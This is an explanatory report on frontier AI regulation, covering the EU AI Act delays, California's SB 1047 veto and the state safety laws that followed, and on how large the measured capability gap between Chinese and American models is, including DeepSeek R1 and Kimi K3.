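| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
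|---|---|---|
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

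The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official European standard can presume that they comply with the matching part of the law, so without standards they would have had to guess how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

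Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus did not fix this. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only delayed the problem for Brussels. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the omnibus did simplify some obligations for smaller organisations, and it banned AI that makes intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

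The omnibus is reasonable evidence that the rules on high-risk AI were unready, and perhaps too heavy. It does not prove that Europe regretted regulating AI, because the EU did not postpone the rules on frontier models, the rules that matter most for the argument about China.

European users have had to wait for several AI products, mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about a month in 2023. That year Google released its chatbot, Bard, in the EU two months later than in most of the world, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe over the use of Europeans' posts for training, and it released a limited version in March 2025. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones for about five months because of a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta also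 withheld open-weight models that could interpret images from Europe, saying that regulation there was unpredictable.

These delays hurt Europeans, who got useful products late or not at all. But, like the waits for registration in China, they are weak evidence that regulation slows frontier AI. The companies also had a reason to publicise the delays, since they were lobbying against the laws they blamed. Chinese companies had trouble with the same rules. Italy's regulator, for example, blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025.

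### Bradford, Draghi and Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has made the best-known case that regulation is not why Europe fell behind. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) acknowledges the lag. American companies account for 73% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and European companies for less than 4%.

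Bradford attributes the gap mainly to four causes other than regulation. The European market is fragmented, so a start-up in Portugal cannot expand into Germany as easily as one in Ohio can expand into Texas. Europe's capital markets are less developed, so growing companies struggle to raise money. Its harsh bankruptcy laws discourage people from taking risks. The EU also does less than the United States to attract talented foreigners. She concludes that America could regulate technology companies without losing the race to China, as long as it kept its strengths in these areas.

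The timing supports Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before the GDPR took effect, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before the AI Act became law. However, Europe adopted a data protection directive in 1995. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Bradford cites as an opponent, argued that if the whole world had strictly followed that directive, there might have been no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon. So Europe was already behind before the laws that critics complain about today, but not before it had privacy law.

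Regulation can also worsen the problems on Bradford's list. Venture capital was already scarcer in Europe than in America, and the study by Jia, Jin and Wagman suggests that the GDPR made it scarcer still. Bradford accepts that the law was a burden for small companies and may have strengthened the largest ones, but she argues that such costs are not the main reason for the gap. A 2% fall in profits cannot explain a difference between 73% and 4%. A fall in funding for start-ups could do more damage, because the missing companies would accumulate year after year, but only if it lasted a long time.

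Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in his 2024 report to the European Commission on European competitiveness that inconsistent and restrictive rules held back innovative companies at every stage of their growth. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

Much of Draghi's report nevertheless agrees with Bradford, since it also identifies a fragmented market and too little money for risky ventures as problems. It says that nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States, but the GDPR didn't take effect until ten years into that period.

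Bradford and Draghi disagree more about what to do. Bradford encourages the EU to keep its ambitious regulation and fix the other problems, while Draghi wants to fix them and cut regulation too. In a speech in September 2025, he said that the GDPR had made data about 20% more expensive for European companies than for American ones. He also called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the omnibus later introduced. His figure closely matches the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, but it sounds much worse without their finding that total costs rose by less than 1%.

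Bradford better explains why Europe has no Google. Draghi is right that a region with Europe's other handicaps was least able to bear the added burden of regulation, and the venture capital results support him. His concern is less pressing for the United States, which has deep capital markets and a single large market.

### From small app makers to frontier companies

The GDPR's costs were heaviest for companies that could not afford lawyers. Large American companies spent an average of about $16 million each preparing for the law, according to figures Bradford cites, and Facebook hired roughly 1,000 people. Spending $16 million would bankrupt most app developers, but the few companies that build frontier models are among the richest start-ups and corporations in history. Paperwork alone is unlikely to make them lose their lead, because the expense is tiny compared with the billions each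 spends on compute.

Rules that take away something a frontier company needs could do more harm. Demirer and colleagues found that a company with less data also gets less out of its computers, because data and computing strongly complement each other. Their estimate of less than 1% describes ordinary businesses. A developer of language models depends far more on data, so a strict limit on what it could use for training might hurt it badly. Compulsory safety tests would instead take time, and studies that count apps, deals and profits don't measure how many months a testing law would take from a six-month lead.

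The findings about small companies apply more directly to the thousands of businesses that build products on frontier models, but they may also apply to future competitors. When Anthropic was new in 2021, investors could not have been sure it would become one of the leaders. A law that discouraged new developers might prevent another such company from emerging. Exempting small developers through a compute threshold would reduce this danger.

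What Europe lost went largely to American companies, which already had the products, the money and most of the market. But Quan (2023), in *Tracing Out International Data Flow*, found that the European share of data-intensive American companies' sales also fell by 8% after the GDPR. They could absorb this loss more easily than a European start-up could.

Europe never had a lead, so its experience cannot show that regulation would make a leader fall behind. An opponent of regulation could still reasonably take it as a warning. When European companies faltered, stronger foreign ones were ready to serve their customers, and if American AI companies faltered, the strongest foreign ones would be Chinese. European law applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and American law could likewise cover Chinese models sold in the United States. It could not cover those sold in Brazil or Indonesia,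 where a regulated American company might have to compete with a Chinese one that followed neither country's safety rules.

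## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

American arguments about regulating frontier AI are usually about state law. Congress has discussed licences and testing since 2023, but states have written the rules that bind frontier developers. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, went first. Its governor vetoed the state's first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws milder than SB 1047.

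### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). A company that adapted someone else's covered model had the same duties if it spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of compute on the extra training.

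The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included disasters on that scale caused by an AI system acting with little human supervision. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

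Before training a covered model, a company had to protect it against theft, write a detailed safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the company controlled, so the maker of an open-weight model did not have to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

Before releasing a model, the company would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a critical harm. If an "unreasonable risk" remained, the company could not have released the model, and could have used it only for training, evaluation and complying with the law. This was the part of the bill that could have slowed capabilities directly. It would have stopped a company from using a dangerous unreleased model to write the company's code. China's filing system does not restrict such internal use.

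The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit and a report to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance.

Under the bill, the attorney general could sue companies that broke these rules, and courts could award damages. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. A company would not be liable merely because somebody misused its model. The main test was whether it had taken reasonable care, and courts could compare its precautions with those of developers of similar models.

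### The campaign against it, and the veto

Opponents said the bill would entrench a few rich companies, stifle start-ups and open-source developers, and let China take the lead (Fortune, 2024). Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, told Fortune that sensible proposals for AI regulation existed but "SB-1047 is not one of them". Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill". Andreessen Horowitz's campaign website, stopsb1047.com, urged Californians to contact their assembly members, according to Transformer.

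OpenAI (2024) made a more careful version of the argument in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. It endorsed the goal of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. It argued that one set of federal rules, rather than "a patchwork of state laws", would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China" and lead the development of global standards. It also said federal agencies had expertise on weapons that a state board would lack. The company warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

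The first half of this is an argument about which government should regulate. A federal law with the same duties would delay American companies just as much, so fear of China is a reason to prefer one only because a single set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. The warning about people leaving was weaker than it sounded. The bill covered any company doing business in the state, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, so moving the head office to Texas would not have exempted a company. Withholding its models from Californians would have, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, whom OpenAI quoted, considered that a real risk. But a company that did so would have lost its customers in the country's most populous state.

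Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His criticism was fair, because the company objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but did not say which test or safeguard would take too long. According to the Longterm Wiki summary of his press release, Wiener also cited endorsements from senior defence officials, who presumably worried about China too.

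The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention China. His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face stringent standards even for basic tasks. Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he thought California should play a part in regulating AI, and wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

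This reasoning gives opponents of regulation little support. If a law's flaw is that it misses dangerous small models, one remedy is a law that covers more companies. The lobbying may have influenced Newsom more than his veto message shows. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations".

### Three laws built around disclosure

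Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks and secure their models. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

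When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

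New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with much higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she negotiated amendments that bring it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amendments, signed in March 2026, cut the penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's financial regulator will enforce the law and can write further rules.

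Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires the yearly outside audit that California had dropped. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that it passed the state House unanimously. The table draws on the texts of the two California bills and the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

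| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Bans release if risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Requires ability to shut down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
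| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws in the right-hand columns requires a company to wait for official approval. Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer there must file a statement of its ownership and contacts and pay a fee before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing.

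The laws could still delay a model indirectly. If a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that passes a certain danger level, releasing one anyway becomes a violation. But the company writes the framework, so the easiest way to avoid a violation is to promise less. The compute threshold leaves another gap, because a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer does not count as a frontier model under any of the three laws, however capable it is.

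### What compliance costs, in dollars and in weeks

When the California legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the added cost is mostly that of making this practice satisfy a court.

Large American companies spent an average of $16 million preparing for the GDPR, which required them to trace personal data through their whole business. Preparing a few safety documents is less work and should cost less, so $16 million is a cautious guess for them.

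If a frontier training run costs $1 billion, ten times the minimum that SB 1047 covered, the $16 million is 1.6% of the cost. If the company takes all of that money out of its compute budget, and normally quadruples its training compute every year, it would fall about four days behind schedule. It would have to lose about 11% of its compute, or $110 million, to fall a month behind, and half, or $500 million, to fall six months behind.

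These figures depend on the assumed growth rate, and they treat compute as the only source of progress. Improvements in algorithms would shorten the delays, because compute would account for only part of each year's gains. Staff time could lengthen them, because few people can test whether a model can design a pathogen, and spending $16 million would not quickly increase their number.

SB 53 requires no waiting period before a release, since a company can publish its report on the day it releases the model. In practice, lawyers and testers might delay each release by, say, two weeks. For comparison, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, or roughly one model every 13 weeks.

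As with registration in China, a two-week review shortens the lead in released models only once, by two weeks, if the engineers keep working on the next model in the meantime. If everyone stops work during each review, a 13-week cycle takes 15 weeks. The company then moves 13% more slowly, and a six-month lead over a Chinese rival that keeps its old pace runs out in a little under four years. None of the three state laws requires work to stop. The 30 days of voluntary federal testing in Trump's June 2026 order would be a longer wait than any state imposes.

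SB 1047 is harder to fit into this calculation because the largest possible delay would have come from its ban on releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban would not have delayed most models, but it could have kept a model that failed its tests from being released or used, even internally, for six months or more. An opponent could reasonably say that one such delay would erase the whole American lead. A supporter would answer that such a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, and that the bill was meant for such cases.

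### Why the burden could grow

The calculation assumes one law, or three similar ones, but opponents worry more that all fifty states could write their own. If they did, and each law cost $16 million to follow, the total would be $800 million, which would hurt even a company that can afford billion-dollar training runs. Conflicting requirements would be worse than duplicated ones, for example if one state required a developer to publish test results and another prohibited it.

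Lawyers who advise the companies disagree about how close the states are to a common standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a common regulatory model because they share definitions, thresholds and structure. Latham & Watkins expects that companies already complying in California and New York will need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), which gives other states a reason to copy them. The evidence so far suggests that a shared model for frontier safety is emerging. But a single legislature could undermine it by departing from it, and states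 also pass many other AI laws, on subjects such as hiring and deepfakes, that don't follow this model.

The Illinois audit requirement may be more of a burden than it looks. Latham & Watkins warns that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the companies. A shortage of auditors would not delay a release, since the audit checks a company's compliance once a year. But it could become a serious obstacle if a later law required an audit before each model's release.

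OpenAI's complaint had narrowed by the time of its next letter to California. Writing to Newsom in August 2025, seven weeks before he signed SB 53, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors with "inconsistent standards". OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which he described as similar to what California was considering, so the company must have found the duties themselves tolerable.

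Liability worries developers because it is hard to predict. A company can budget for a $1 million fine, but under SB 1047 it would have had to guess what a jury might consider "reasonable care" for a technology without settled standards. A cautious lawyer might have advised waiting. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". The EU's experience supports Meta's objection, since the EU later had to postpone its high-risk rules partly for lack of standards.

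The cost would set smaller developers back further. In the example above, $16 million is 16% of a $100 million training run, and losing that much compute would put a company more than six weeks behind. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by exempting companies with revenue under $500 million from its expensive duties, though even a small company must publish basic information about a frontier model. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so a new company with rich investors and no sales would have faced all its rules.

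Open-weight developers had the best reason to fear SB 1047. The safety plans it required had to address what other people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. A company that publishes a model's weights, unlike one that only sells access, cannot cut off a user who does this, so it might have decided not to publish them. Meta warned that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". If American companies stopped releasing open-weight models, many of those businesses would turn to Chinese ones.

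This is the most convincing argument connecting SB 1047 with China. It concerns adoption, which Brad Smith of Microsoft thought would decide the race, so it does not depend on OpenAI or Google losing time at the frontier. It hardly applies to the laws that states passed, because SB 53 requires open-weight developers to publish their assessments and follow their own frameworks but does not forbid them from releasing their models.

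### Washington against the states

Opponents also tried to stop state regulation altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects the arguments for this moratorium. The leader of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", a lobbyist warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements said "we can't let China get the upper hand".

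On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on imitations of musicians' voices, had briefly agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years. The margin overstates the opposition, because once she withdrew from that agreement the moratorium had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, many Republicans who wanted to beat China were unwilling to cancel their own states' laws to do it.

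The moratorium also went well beyond OpenAI's 2024 request for federal rules to replace state rules, because it would have blocked state rules without replacing them. It covered laws that have little to do with frontier capabilities, such as rules on AI in hiring, where Sunstein's point about domestic harm applies and competition with China is irrelevant. The law professors Arbel and Tokson object that people use talk of a race to exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis that Americans accept for drugs, cars and power plants. They do think an American lead is a benefit that should be weighed with the others.

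Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too onerous, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the effect depended on judges and on how much states feared losing the money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law the following July and said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling.

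By late 2026 California's SB 53 had been in force for almost a year, and New York's law and Illinois's registration rule were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The states have made it fairly easy for Congress to replace these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard if that standard includes outside audits. A federal law could also be stricter than any of the three state laws.

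Later in 2026, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the main sponsors of the three laws urged AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down until safety research caught up. They had to ask because the laws do not require companies to slow down. The lawmakers said in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* that such a pact would not replace legislation.

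## DeepSeek, Kimi and the measured gap between American and Chinese models

A law that delays American companies by three months would use up most of a four-month lead over China, but would hardly matter if the lead were three years. In Foreign Affairs, three specialists in Chinese AI answered the warnings of Altman and Schmidt by arguing that China's large language models were "years, not months" behind (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). Chinese researchers had told the specialists that the gap was at least two or three years, so the specialists concluded that American politicians could regulate from a position of strength.

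The essay described some unimpressive Chinese models. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, but only because it combined several models. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT, with prerecorded demonstrations.

The estimate has not held up. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability score, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. The Chinese researchers may have meant that their best models in 2023 resembled American models from 2020 or 2021. Even if that was true, it was a poor guide to how soon China would match GPT-4, because a company that follows others can make the same progress in less time.

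The essay was most accurate about chips. Of the Chinese models it covered, 17 used Nvidia's chips and three used Chinese ones. DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips too, and Chinese companies' main handicap is still a shortage of compute.

Toner, Xiao and Ding also wrote that China relied on research published abroad, "like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream", so its progress would probably slow if others slowed. Chinese companies have since produced important ideas of their own, which weakens this claim. Nobody has tested the prediction, because the leaders have never slowed down.

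The essay was too pessimistic about how censorship would affect Chinese AI. It predicted that developers would struggle because they had only crude ways of controlling what a model wrote. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models couldn't count to ten, since eight and nine suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. But Chinese developers have since built models that are both censored and useful. The essay also warned about a draft rule that would have made companies verify the truth of their training data, but regulators softened it before it took effect.

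The essay acknowledged that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". Besides citing the size of America's lead, it argued that China regulated more heavily and that well-designed rules need not obstruct innovation. A lead of a few months doesn't weaken those two arguments, but it contradicts the essay's reassurance that America had years to spare.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The company showed that o1 improved with more training and with more time to reason. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

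DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to DeepSeek's paper, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the full version of o1.

DeepSeek owed a lot to other companies. Google had published the transformer, the basic design of almost every large language model, in 2017. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model think for longer would unlock new abilities, and OpenAI showed with its reasoning model o1 that the idea worked at scale. Arbel and Tokson consider this the most important thing OpenAI gave away. Competitors could then invest in reasoning models with much less risk.

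DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's models directly. Arbel and Tokson note that V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation. DeepSeek said its training data came from the web, which contains a lot of text that OpenAI's models wrote. Either way, DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it.

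The most original part of the work was an experimental version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it for correct answers in the right format without showing it any worked solutions. During training, its score on the competition rose from about 16% to 71%, and it began to write longer solutions and check its own work.

DeepSeek had also invented a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. A common earlier method uses a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing. DeepSeek's method instead has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the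 model strongly towards what worked. When every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem.

V3 was efficient. It had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word, and it did much of its arithmetic at low precision to save time and memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that it scored 94.1 on a combination of four tests in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

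DeepSeek's report on V3 put the cost of the model's final training run at less than $6 million, which newspapers reported as the cost of matching OpenAI. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and explicitly left out earlier research and experiments. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. Neither sum includes salaries or the price of buying the chips.

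Amodei argued at the time that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, and had done so for much less money, but that the saving was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. He had an interest in playing down a competitor, but he was right that comparing one company's final training run with another's whole budget greatly exaggerates the difference in cost.

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss that any American company had suffered. Investors feared that cheaper models would reduce demand for its chips. President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek had published R1's weights and much of its method, so the leading American labs could copy its techniques. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built its models.

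### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Chinese models did not steadily catch up with American ones after R1. *How far behind are open models?* analysed results from 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. It found that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, was smallest around R1's release. In November 2025 Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

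Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, was a much larger step. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Kimi K3 did less well in government tests of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

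For the next three months Chinese companies released mostly small, fast models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagship models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) described people in China asking whether the country's models were finished, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. American companies had just strengthened their defences against distillation, so many people saw the lull as proof that Chinese progress had depended on distillation.

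Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, second only to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5. The near-tie did not last. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's index.

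### Counting a gap in months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a fixed index. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, counting from the release of the first version of o1. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, though neither model had changed. The gap grows by a day every day until the trailing developer releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. An estimate made in the week of a Chinese launch will therefore be much smaller than one made a few months later.

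The method also measures only past progress. On 3 December the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 93 days are the time since American companies passed 337, and don't show how long Chinese companies will take to reach 368. Dborin's *Prediction* measured the gap the same way and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best one three months behind.

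CAISI uses a more elaborate statistical method, borrowed from school examinations. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It then estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so it is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five fields, including mathematics and hacking.

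CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro this way in April 2026 and converted the results to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and CAISI found that American models had tended to lead by roughly eight months.

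Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reports the gap in scores rather than months. One of its measures comes from a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's rating was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024, 1.7% higher in February 2025 and 2.7% higher in March 2026. A 1.7% gap means people would have preferred the American model in about 53 of 100 comparisons, so most of them would barely have noticed the difference. But the voters mostly ask everyday questions, which a weaker model can answer almost as well as a stronger one.

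These are the main estimates in months:

| Source | When | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
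| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | 8 months |
| British AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, overall | 3 months |

The comparisons with open-weight models are a reasonable guide to how far behind Chinese models are, because the best open-weight models have recently been Chinese. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost six months behind the frontier in December, about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

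### Why the estimates differ

Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for hacking concern different models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identified GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at hacking in October, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warned that some of these scores came from only a few tests.

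The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI estimated about eight. V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of science questions, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test that requires a model to rewrite a program in another language. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not select them based on DeepSeek's scores.

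A developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test, or the answers can leak into its training data by accident. Either problem would make the gap look smaller than it is if the follower relied more on well-known tests than the leader did. Across its 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* put open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

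SPAR (2026), a research project that compared 194 published results with independent ones, found that developers' own scores were five percentage points higher on average. It detected no significant difference in this respect between American and Chinese companies, so the results don't support the conclusion that Chinese companies are unusually dishonest about their scores. The gap between the two countries' models varied almost fivefold depending on how it was measured.

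Distillation could also produce a model whose test scores overstate how well it works. A student model can learn to imitate a stronger model's answers to typical questions without learning to recover when a long job goes wrong. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than short tasks. The institute also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not carry out a long plan.

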